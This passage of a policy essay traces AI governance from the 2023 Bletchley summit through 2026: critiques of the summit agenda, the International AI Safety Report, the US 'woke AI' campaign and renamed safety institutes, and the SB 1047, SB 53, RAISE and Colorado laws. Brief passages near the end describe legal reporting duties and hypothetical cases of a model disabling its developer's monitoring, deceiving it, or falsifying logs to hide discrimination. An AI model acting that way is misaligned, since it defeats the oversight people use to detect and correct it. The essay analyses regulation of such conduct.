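Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent an open letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists signatories including the British and American trade union federations, Amnesty International, Privacy International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say over data and AI, coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group.

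The signatories thought the agenda gave too much attention to remote existential risks when algorithms were already firing workers and profiling loan applicants. They also objected to the guest list, writing that the people most affected by AI "have been marginalised by the Summit" while the companies that build frontier systems helped to shape the rules.

The organisers answered the first complaint by saying that other bodies were dealing with present harms. The Open Rights Group was not reassured, because British public bodies were themselves using automated decisions that exposed citizens to error and bias. Amnesty International wanted the summit's commitments to lead to regulation centred on human rights, and warned against "alarmist narratives".

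Some critics also objected to the word "frontier". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who had called it a "moving-target term" that leaves existing models out of regulation. He was responding to an industry definition that covered only models more capable than the best existing ones. The British government's definition covers models that "match or exceed" the best existing ones, so it includes the strongest current models but still excludes the software used in a benefits office.

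The complaint about the guest list was harder to answer. The government had met civil-society groups in September and supported several public events, but it limited the summit to around 100 participants. The signatories acknowledged some involvement but called it "selective and limited". A union official who attends a workshop in October has less influence than a company executive at the summit in November. The TUC's Kate Bell said that "tech bros and politicians" shouldn't be the only people to shape the future of AI.

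The letter's signatories also made a continuum argument, writing that tackling present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". The White House committee had said something similar in 2016. The signatories used the argument to ask for a different agenda, whereas the organisers had defined safety broadly but kept the agenda narrow. Both sides accepted that the risks were connected, but this did not settle which should come first.

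Heather Ashby, a foreign policy specialist, also wanted governments to address both sets of risks. In *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, she rejected the idea that limited resources force a choice, and thought the countries that build AI had too much say at meetings like Bletchley. She preferred the United Nations, where poorer countries have seats. But she didn't explain how a body with a fixed budget should divide its time, which is partly what the distraction charge is about.

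On the safety side, Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, agreed to lead a scientific report that the summit commissioned. He later thanked the British government for starting the process and letting the scientists work independently. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament listed the report among the summit's results, along with Britain's new AI Safety Institute.

### Seoul, Paris and Delhi

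The titles of the later meetings suggest a change of emphasis. The AI Seoul Summit took place in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026.

Misuse and loss of control stayed on the agenda mainly through Bengio's report, which his team prepared for each meeting. The host governments increasingly wrote about other subjects. In a joint foreword for the Paris summit, the French and British ministers called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation", though they said nobody would adopt it without safety. At the summit, Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation. For the Delhi summit, India's minister Ashwini Vaishnaw linked safety to inclusion and asked for fair access to computing power and data.

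A wider agenda did not satisfy human-rights groups either. *India AI Summit*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, criticised the Delhi meeting for neglecting workers whose pay depends on algorithms and communities whose data AI companies take. A government can support access to AI while ignoring demands for protection from it.

### Bias enters the scientific report, then leaves

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), presented in Seoul, covered malicious use first in its chapter on risks. It acknowledged some evidence that certain malicious uses might not yet pose serious risks.

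The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025, with 96 contributing experts. It sorted the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories by how the harm comes about. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) kept these categories but removed much of what was in them.

| Category | January 2025 | February 2026 |
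|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyberattacks; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | unreliability; **bias**; loss of control | unreliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | jobs; the global research divide; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | jobs; human autonomy |

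The 2025 edition comes closer to real integration than Biden's order or the declaration. It treats both bias and loss of control as unintended harm caused by a system, and gives them similar space, eight and ten pages. *Concrete Problems* had defined accidents in almost the same way in 2016 but left out fairness. Bengio's team also distinguished the two by evidence, counting bias among the well-established harms and calling loss of control hypothetical, with expert opinion ranging from implausible to likely. But like every account that treats bias as an accident, the classification leaves out intentional discrimination.

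Bengio and his co-writers dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment from the 2026 report. They said they had narrowed it to "emerging risks", those arising at the frontier of AI's capabilities, because policymakers had least evidence there. They expected other bodies, including a new UN scientific panel, to cover the rest. The Bletchley summit's organisers had given much the same reason in 2023, and the report's introduction cites the declaration's paragraph on the frontier in support.

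Some present harms remained in the shorter report, including scams and sexual images made without consent. Most of the harms that were dropped involve no malicious user and don't require an especially capable model. Coverage of loss of control fell from ten pages to eight, but its share of the pages on risks rose from about a ninth to about a sixth.

Carina Prunkl, one of the report's two lead writers, had criticised the split between near-term and long-term concerns in 2020. Charlotte Stix and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who were in the writing group, had also looked for ways to join the fields. People who believe the risks are connected can still decide that one report should not cover them all, so this choice should not be put down to indifference to present harms.

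The list of governments behind the report also changed. In 2025, the advisory panel included a nominee from the US Department of Commerce. The countries named in the 2026 edition include China but not the United States.

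## 2024 to 2026: the campaign against "woke AI" and its effect on AI safety

The 2026 International AI Safety Report left bias for other bodies to cover. A year earlier, the Trump administration had begun removing the topic of bias from federal work on AI because its officials regarded much of the work on bias as censorship. They called the results "woke AI", "woke" being a hostile word for progressive views on race and gender. They also dropped the word "safety". If they did so because Biden and others had tied safety to bias, then the continuum argument can lose support as well as win it.

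### An investor's list of enemies

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen attacked both AI ethics and AI safety in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023, shortly before Biden signed his order. He described a sixty-year campaign "against technology and against life". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) printed the names he thought the campaign used. "Existential risk" comes first, and "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and the precautionary principle appear further down. Andreessen treated the two fields as one enemy, although people in them had spent much of that year criticising each other.

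His main argument was about deaths. He thought AI could prevent many of them, from car crashes to pandemics, so impeding it was "a form of murder", in the words that 404 Media quoted. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year, and a pause delayed this by six months. The pause would cost 500,000 lives. It would still save more lives than it cost if it reduced the chance of an extinction that killed eight billion people by more than

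500,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.00625%

or one in 16,000. The murder charge therefore works only if a pause would do almost nothing to prevent extinction, which may be why Andreessen needed existential risk on his list.

### The Gemini images

Bias work came to look like censorship partly because of how developers do it. An image generator learns from existing pictures, so it may draw nearly every doctor as a white man unless the developer intervenes. The developer can tell the system to vary people's race and sex, which works well for "a doctor" but badly for "a Founding Father". A user who asks for a Founding Father and gets a Black woman may conclude that the company is putting its politics ahead of the facts.

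In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini wrongly depicted historical figures, including Nazi-era German soldiers, as racially diverse. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people without accounting for cases where a range was clearly wrong.

This was an accident by the definition in *Concrete Problems*. Google used variety as a stand-in for fair portrayal, and the system produced variety even where it made no sense. A proponent of the continuum argument could have used it as a textbook example. Critics saw a deliberate policy, and they were partly right, because Google had chosen to ask for variety, though it hadn't wanted these results.

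Elon Musk helped spread the charge. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of a March 2025 WIRED article, describes a meme he posted that February that labeled Gemini and OpenAI "racist" and "woke". Musk had paid for most of the first AI safety grants in 2015 and signed the pause letter in 2023, so a person could fear advanced AI and also despise "woke AI". He also ran xAI, which competes with Google and OpenAI.

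Republican politicians connected the complaint to Biden's order, which covered bias as well as biological weapons. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, said the AI safety standards that NIST was writing were woke and a way to control speech. In their July 2024 election platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, which they said "hinders AI Innovation" and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas". They wanted AI development to be based on free speech and "Human Flourishing". They put both complaints in one sentence, so the platform doesn't show which mattered more to them.

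### Revocation and the Paris speech

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists 78 orders and memoranda for revocation. Biden's AI order is the 59th, between one on Covid vaccination and one on sanctions over the West Bank. Trump opened the order by saying that diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) had "corrupted" American institutions, and he also complained that climate policy had overburdened businesses with regulation. He gave no reason for revoking the AI order.

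Trump's revocation left his advisers some choice. He told them to review everything agencies had done under the listed orders and to "rescind, replace, or amend" it where appropriate, so they could have proposed keeping the parts on weapons and hacking. In a second order that month, which WIRED quoted, he asked for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He added that when a huge company asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

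Vance next brought up image generators that had shown George Washington as black and America's First World War soldiers as women. He presented both safety rules and altered images as something powerful institutions were imposing on ordinary people. The speech lasted over fifteen minutes, but he spent little more than a minute on ideological bias in AI and much longer on regulation, energy and industry.

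*Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes Vance as saying that his approach did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". Still, nobody from the US AI Safety Institute was in the American delegation.

### Britain drops "safety" three days later

On 14 February, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in Britain's Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

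Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, writing that it brought the institute "into line with public expectations". He told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities staff had "always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). His department would deal with bias elsewhere, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on discrimination.

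Kyle's claim of continuity is partly fair, because the British government had said much the same under a Conservative prime minister before the Bletchley summit. But the phrase "freedom of speech" was new, and it was an odd thing to rule out at an institute that tests models for dangerous abilities. Fortune (2025) took the phrase to mean that the institute would stop focusing on disinformation as well as bias. If so, Kyle's department had adopted Vance's way of describing the subject.

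Kyle continued to warn about loss of control. Citing Bengio's report, he told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that Britain must not ignore these risks. He endorsed the safety community's central concern much more clearly than any of the American statements did that year.

### The American institute loses its name

Trump's January orders left the US AI Safety Institute in place, but people feared its staff would lose their jobs. In February, Fortune contrasted the expected cuts with comments by Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, who had praised NIST's scientists and AI work at his confirmation hearing three weeks earlier.

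NIST, the institute's parent agency, changed the agreement that outside research partners sign. WIRED reported in March that the new version no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills expected of partners. NIST asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", which echoes the Republican platform. The new version also dropped work on labelling synthetic content and tracing where content came from.

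Stella Biderman runs Eleuther, a research non-profit that is a partner of the institute. She said the changes came "pretty much" straight from the White House and that the institute had to rewrite its plan "to continue to exist". WIRED could not establish whether anyone at the White House was involved, or whether the new wording would change most researchers' work.

On 3 June, Lutnick announced the institute's new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The statement also assigns the centre to test AI for threats to national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Companies would take part under voluntary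 agreements. The centre would also examine foreign models for hidden flaws and represent American interests against burdensome foreign regulation.

FedScoop reported that the renamed body's primary role appeared "more or less the same". That was mostly true of security testing, but according to WIRED, the institute under Biden was also responsible for finding out whether models could become deceptive and dangerous as they advanced. Lutnick's statement did not list that problem, and its "demonstrable" standard is a poor fit for a danger that people want to detect before anyone can show it exists.

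### "Preventing Woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), the order that gave the campaign its name. It gives three examples of the problem: one model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers; another refused to celebrate white people's achievements but would celebrate other people's; and a third answered that a user shouldn't "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Trump called DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI", so the word Harris had used for an unjust imprisonment was now used for an inaccurate picture.

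His order applies only to large language models that federal agencies buy. They must follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** models should give truthful answers to factual questions, put accuracy first, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** developers should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

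A vendor can satisfy the second principle by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions and test results. If the vendor breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. Trump allowed exceptions for national security systems and wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how private companies' models work.

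These requirements are milder than the order's title suggests, and people in AI ethics had long asked for similar disclosure. The order's definition of DEI is more of a problem for them. It includes discrimination by race or sex, which they also oppose, but also "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", concepts many of them use to explain discrimination. Suppose a vendor finds that its model rates women's job applications too low because past managers did. The vendor could justify correcting this as improving accuracy, but might hesitate to describe the cause in its documents.

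TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* describes two other orders that Trump signed alongside the one on "woke" AI, covering exports of American AI and the building of data centres. The administration also published *America's AI Action Plan* that day. The plan recommends less regulation and removing references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from NIST's guide to managing AI risk. It also recommends research on how to understand and control AI systems, tests of the most advanced models for national security risks, and screening of synthetic DNA orders, which Biden's executive order had also promoted.

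The table compares what happened to each kind of work in the two countries.

| Subject | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | NIST removed "AI fairness" from partner agreements and added "ideological bias" | outside the institute's focus, with some work elsewhere in government |
| Misinformation and synthetic media | NIST removed work on labelling and tracing content | the institute would not focus on "freedom of speech" |
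| Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | testing continued under voluntary agreements | testing continued |
| Loss of control | missing from the centre's listed priorities, though the Action Plan supported research on control | still part of the institute's work |
| Reports from developers of the largest models | Trump ended the legal duty | the institute relied on partnerships with companies |
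| The word "safety" | gone from the institute's name in June 2025 | gone in February 2025 |

### Did bundling sink AI safety?

One explanation for these losses is that AI safety was attacked along with bias work because Biden had put both in one executive order. Trump introduced his revocations with an attack on DEI, NIST deleted "AI safety" and "AI fairness" in the same edit, and Lutnick complained of censorship. Tests for dangerous biology and hacking, which were hard to call woke, survived. In 2023, senators of both parties had been alarmed about the possibility of a biological attack, so a narrower order might have had Republican defenders.

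Another explanation is that Republicans and the technology industry wanted less regulation and would have got rid of Biden's rules anyway. Andreessen had attacked the idea of existential risk from AI months before the Gemini images. In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the Paris speech as a rejection of European-style precaution. Michael Richards, of the US Chamber of Commerce, called it a "much-needed paradigm shift" and noted that Vance's worries about regulation echoed the Chamber's own. This praise is good evidence that business groups wanted the change but weaker evidence that they caused it.

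It helps to separate what a measure was about from what it required of companies.

| | Placed new duties on companies | Cost companies little |
|---|---|---|
| **Security** | reports on the largest models: ended | voluntary testing: kept |
| **Bias** | few new duties in Biden's order | fairness research and content labelling: cut |

Dislike of regulation explains why the administration dropped the reporting requirement for the largest models better than the bundling of present harms with extinction risk alone. Companies did not have to cover bias in these reports, so an opponent of DEI had little reason to object to them. Trump's advisers reviewed Biden's measures and could have proposed a narrow replacement, but none of the three July 2025 orders restored the requirement.

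A desire for less regulation doesn't explain the cuts to bias work. Fairness research by willing partners costs a company almost nothing, so an administration that only wanted less regulation could have left it alone. The campaign against DEI explains the cuts better.

Bundling present harms with extinction risk probably gave opponents an easier target and helped to discredit the word "safety". There is little evidence that it led the Trump administration to drop a binding safety rule it would otherwise have kept. Nobody can know what would have happened in 2024 if there had been two separate orders, though, and Republicans might never have promised to repeal one that dealt only with weapons.

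Britain is an imperfect test of both explanations. Labour was not campaigning against DEI, and the institute had no power to impose rules that companies might want to remove. Kyle still dropped "safety" from the institute's name and ruled out bias as a focus three days after Vance's speech. He may have wanted to please Washington, although his stated reasons were public expectations, national security and economic growth. The Chamber of Commerce quickly cited the British change as a sign that other countries were coming to share Vance's view. Britain at least shows that a government that is not hostile to work on discrimination can still separate bias from security, while continuing to work on loss of control.

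### Survival or surrender

Some people who worked on AI's present harms saw the separation as a surrender. An unnamed researcher at one of the American institute's partner organisations told WIRED that many AI researchers had "cozied up to Republicans" to keep a place in discussions of AI safety. The researcher expected the changes to leave ordinary people with AI that was "unfair, discriminatory, unsafe". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute criticised Britain's change in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

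One anonymous source can't show how many researchers made such a bargain, but a statement by Brad Carson illustrates what the critics had in mind. Carson is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards. His colleague MacKenzie quoted him welcoming the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". That was a reasonable response for a campaigner who mainly feared AI-assisted weapons, but people who had helped the institute look for discrimination would have taken it to mean that their work was not part of the core mission.

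In Tech Policy Press, Smith (2025) rejected the idea that work on bias is ideological, and pointed out that NIST's earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to look for bias and discrimination in model outputs. The Gemini case supports Smith's view, because testers who want to know whether a model changes the race of historical figures have to run an ordinary bias test, in which they ask for many pictures and count the errors by group. A government that wants to reduce "ideological bias" also needs people who can measure it in either direction. WIRED mentioned a 2021 study that found Twitter's recommendation algorithm was more likely to show people right-leaning views.

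Whether the surrender was worthwhile depends on what safety campaigners got in return. They kept a federal institute whose scientists tested advanced models, but they did not get a binding rule. The institute was valuable, and Biderman thought it might not have survived without the surrender.

### After the separation

Some work on bias survived, but for a narrower purpose. In May 2026, NIST removed "Safety" from the name of a research consortium it had founded with more than 280 organisations, and put more emphasis on innovation and adoption. FedScoop traced the change to the Action Plan and saw it as part of a continuing move away from safety. One of the consortium's six new groups has "bias" in its name and will look for ways to deal with misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning so that intelligence analysts can rely on language models. No group is devoted to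 harms such as an algorithm wrongly refusing someone a loan. NIST also restarted the consortium's group on chemical and biological security.

Britain's AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. Its stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, and it also develops and tests ways to reduce those risks.

Trump still opposed AI restrictions after the bias work was gone, which suggests that this work was not the main thing that turned his administration against AI safety. In September 2026, technology leaders including Anthropic's Dario Amodei were warning about advanced AI and asking for limits. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported that Trump blamed efforts to restrict AI on a conspiracy and considered himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI.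 He wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, described this as a personal war on "AI doomers".

Trump also asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). Vance raised the same question that day. He said that AI has obvious risks, but that companies "begging the government to regulate them" feel like a "Trojan horse" (IANS, 2026, *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation*). He wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules and to "regulate smartly" while staying ahead of China. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reported that he said Americans should not be scared.

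Vance had made nearly the same argument about large companies in Paris, so his suspicion of the industry's motives outlasted the bias work. The argument also resembles the self-interest objection that AI ethics scholars raised in 2023, although most of them wanted stricter regulation of existing products. In October, according to Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026), he compared the commotion over AI and the attempts to regulate it to governments' response to the Covid pandemic. He was complaining about official overreaction, and his target was less DEI than the precaution that Andreessen had attacked in 2023.

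The administration's actions did not entirely match its words. Axios reported that same September that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", with a channel for discussing AI incidents. By December, American security agencies were also acting on the weaknesses AI had found in encryption. As with the testing that survived in 2025, officials were willing to act on AI risks they could treat as matters of national security.

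Many conservatives fear AI for reasons unrelated to biased algorithms. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has attacked AI companies over lost jobs and over chatbots that harm children. Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist, objects to a few technology companies building superintelligence. In *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, Galbraith (2026) didn't believe Vance's half-sceptical talk about AI, but thought other Republicans would copy it as they tried to move beyond Trump. Job losses and harm to children are present harms too, so a campaigner could make the continuum argument to these conservatives by starting with these harms instead of a biased hiring model.

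## Laws that separate catastrophe from discrimination

President Trump could undo Biden's order with a signature because it was not a statute. Congress had passed no general law on AI, so the first broad American AI statutes came from the states. In May 2024 Colorado enacted SB 24-205, a law against algorithmic discrimination, and in August California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks. Inside Global Tech suggested that each could become a "de facto standard" for the country. Biden's order had treated the two kinds of risk together, but each of these bills left out the other's subject. This makes it possible to compare their requirements and to ask whether a narrow bill passes more easily.

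### California and New York define a catastrophe

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote both of California's bills. The first, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), is about "critical harm", which it defines mainly as harm caused in one of three ways. Someone could use a model to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties, a term for which the bill gives no number. A model could attack critical infrastructure or give precise instructions for doing so. Or a model with little human supervision could do something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The last two count if they cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

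Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which sets a threshold for deaths and adds "evading the control" of its developer or user to the list of ways a model could cause a catastrophe.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | over 10²⁶ training operations, costing over $100 million | over 10²⁶ training operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue over $500 million |
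| Harm | mass casualties, or in most cases $500 million in damage | more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident |
| Main duties | be able to shut the model down; follow a safety protocol; don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model |
| Outside audit | every year from 2026 | not required |
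| Incident reports | within 72 hours | within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million |

SB 1047 and SB 53 differ more in their duties than in their definitions. Under SB 1047, a court could have decided that a company should not have released a model because it was too dangerous. Under SB 53, the company chooses its own safety standard and breaks the law if it doesn't publish or follow that standard.

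Both texts exclude harm from information that people could already get elsewhere, which is close to Kapoor and Bommasani's idea of marginal risk.

SB 53 also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, even if nobody has been hurt. This applies only when the deception happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses much the same definitions. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, both states count only harm from a single incident, and both list deception of the developer as a type of incident. New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, and its penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

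### Colorado's law and its repeal

SB 24-205 defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. Including "impact" meant that the definition covered a hiring model that nobody meant to be unfair. The law applied to "high-risk" systems, whatever the size of the model, if they played a substantial part in decisions about things such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare.

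Colorado's original AI Act put duties on the developers who made the AI systems it covered and the deployers who used them. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* lists the main ones: taking reasonable care to prevent discrimination, running risk-management programmes, completing annual impact assessments, and notifying the attorney general of any discrimination.

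None of these duties took effect. Colorado's legislature moved the start date from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April, arguing, according to CFO Dive, that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat who had doubted the law from the start, signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which applies from January 2027.

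Colorado's replacement law still requires notice of automated decisions, record-keeping and human review. It drops the duty to prevent discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) noted, and according to CFO Dive it no longer refers to algorithmic discrimination. Employers must still obey ordinary civil-rights law, but the state no longer requires them to check their software for discrimination before somebody complains.

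The law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the retreat to the advice of a bipartisan committee and to fears of overregulation, reflected in federal attempts to block state AI laws. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that the first was "pretty aggressive".

### One company with two products

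Suppose a company called Northfield has revenue of $2 billion and spends $300 million on computing to train a general model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It also sells a tool built on that model that ranks job applicants. A hospital in Denver buys the tool. Suppose too that SB 53 and Colorado's original law both apply.

| | Frontier model, under SB 53 | Hiring tool, under SB 24-205 | Shared work |
|---|---|---|---|
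| Documentation | public safety framework, and a report on each model | information for the hospital about the tool's uses and limits | some, such as records of versions and known faults |
| Risk assessment | can it help make weapons, commit crimes unsupervised or escape control? | does it disadvantage women, disabled people or other protected groups? | very little |
| Incident reports | to California's Office of Emergency Services | to Colorado's attorney general, within 90 days | the procedure, but seldom the incident |
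| People affected | no individual notice | notice, reasons for a rejection and a chance to appeal | none |
| The customer | no duties | its own impact assessment and risk programme | none |

Suppose the tool marks down applicants with gaps in their careers, and so rejects a disproportionate number of mothers. Northfield and the hospital would have to tell Colorado's attorney general. Northfield would not have to report this to California, even if the tool had done it to a million women, because nobody has died and the model has not done anything on SB 53's list.

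If the general model instead disabled Northfield's monitoring and hid that it had done so, California law might require a report within 15 days. Colorado's law would not apply, because a model can do this without treating anyone unfairly.

One kind of incident could fall under both laws. Suppose the hiring tool is an agent that falsifies its logs to hide that it has been screening out disabled applicants. Northfield would have to report the screening to Colorado, and perhaps the falsified logs to California if they showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The same engineers could investigate both. Advocates of a shared remedy have this sort of case in mind, but it requires a system that is both biased and deceptive.

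Brauner and Chan's main example of a shared remedy was the independent audit. SB 1047 would have made Northfield hire an auditor every year to check its compliance with rules about critical harm. The auditor would have had no reason to compare how often the hiring tool selected men and women. The bill's definition of a full shutdown also included software built on the model, so Northfield would have needed a way to switch off the hiring tool. But the bill gave it no reason to switch the tool off over discrimination.

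The same division applies even to whistleblower protection. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law's disclosure rules. A Northfield engineer who reported that the hiring tool was rejecting mothers would have to rely on other laws for protection.

So the shared-remedy claim is right about administration but mostly wrong about testing. Northfield could use one compliance office, one set of logs and one procedure for alerting officials, so the second set of duties would cost it less than the first. It would still need different experiments, and probably different experts. A law could require one auditor to look for both problems, but none of these laws does. Colorado's replacement law reduces the overlap further, because it drops the annual assessments and leaves mainly record-keeping in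 common.

The penalties don't match the size of the harms. Under SB 1047, Northfield could have owed $30 million for a first serious violation and $90 million for another. SB 53's maximum of $1 million is 0.05% of Northfield's revenue. Colorado's limit is $20,000 per violation, so if a court counted 1,500 applicants as separate violations, the total could reach $30 million.

### Who took which side

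Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Musk gave it cautious support. CFO Dive listed advocacy groups and Hollywood among its backers, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. Actors were already fighting studios over digital copies of their faces and voices, a present harm that the bill did not address.

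SB 53 attracted a broader alliance. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the sponsors as Encode Justice, a youth-led AI campaign; the Secure AI Project; and Economic Security California Action, an economic policy group. It describes the supporters as a large coalition of civil society, labour and AI safety groups, along with Anthropic. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* names the Service Employees International Union among them. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, and three more trade bodies opposed it unless amended.

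SB 53 also gave some of these supporters something besides protection from catastrophe. It sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for "safe, ethical, equitable" AI. Three of the consortium's 14 seats are for labour organisations and three are for groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. The seats depend on the legislature providing the money, and the consortium has no say over what frontier developers must report. This is a modest form of bundling, far short of a rule against discrimination.

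Musk's position is the clearest sign that some supporters of catastrophe laws would reject one that also covered discrimination. He backed SB 1047, which would have placed heavy duties on large developers, including his own company, xAI. Less than two years later, xAI sued to stop Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. It complained that the law was vague, though "unreasonable risk" in SB 1047 is hardly more precise than "algorithmic discrimination", which rests on decades of civil-rights cases.

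### Did the narrow scope help?

California offers an unusually good comparison because the same governor received two bills on the same subject from the same senator, a year apart. Newsom vetoed the first partly because he considered it too narrow. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it ignored whether people used a system in risky settings, for "critical decision-making" or with sensitive data. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the largest ones. Someone in AI ethics could have made much of this argument, and a hiring tool is a good example of the critical decision-making Newsom meant.

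But SB 53 omits all the same things. It still covers only the largest models, and most of its duties apply only to companies above a revenue threshold, which SB 1047 didn't have. Newsom signed it, so either he had changed his mind about scope or scope had not been his deciding reason for vetoing SB 1047.

The duties had changed much more. The Assembly committee called SB 53 "very light-touch" and listed the concessions Wiener had made to opponents during the session, which included dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million. The committee had already passed a stricter version by 10 votes to 0, and the legislature had passed SB 1047 comfortably in 2024, so lawmakers were probably not the main obstacle. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found a similar move from liability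 to transparency in New York and Michigan, partly in response to the row over SB 1047.

Colorado's two laws fit the same pattern. The first, like California's, dealt with only one end of the continuum, and it failed. The second covers many of the same decisions with lighter duties, and it passed. Across these four measures, how much a law demanded of companies predicts its fate better than whether it concerned catastrophe or discrimination. The exception is that Polis signed Colorado's more demanding law in 2024, though it never took effect.

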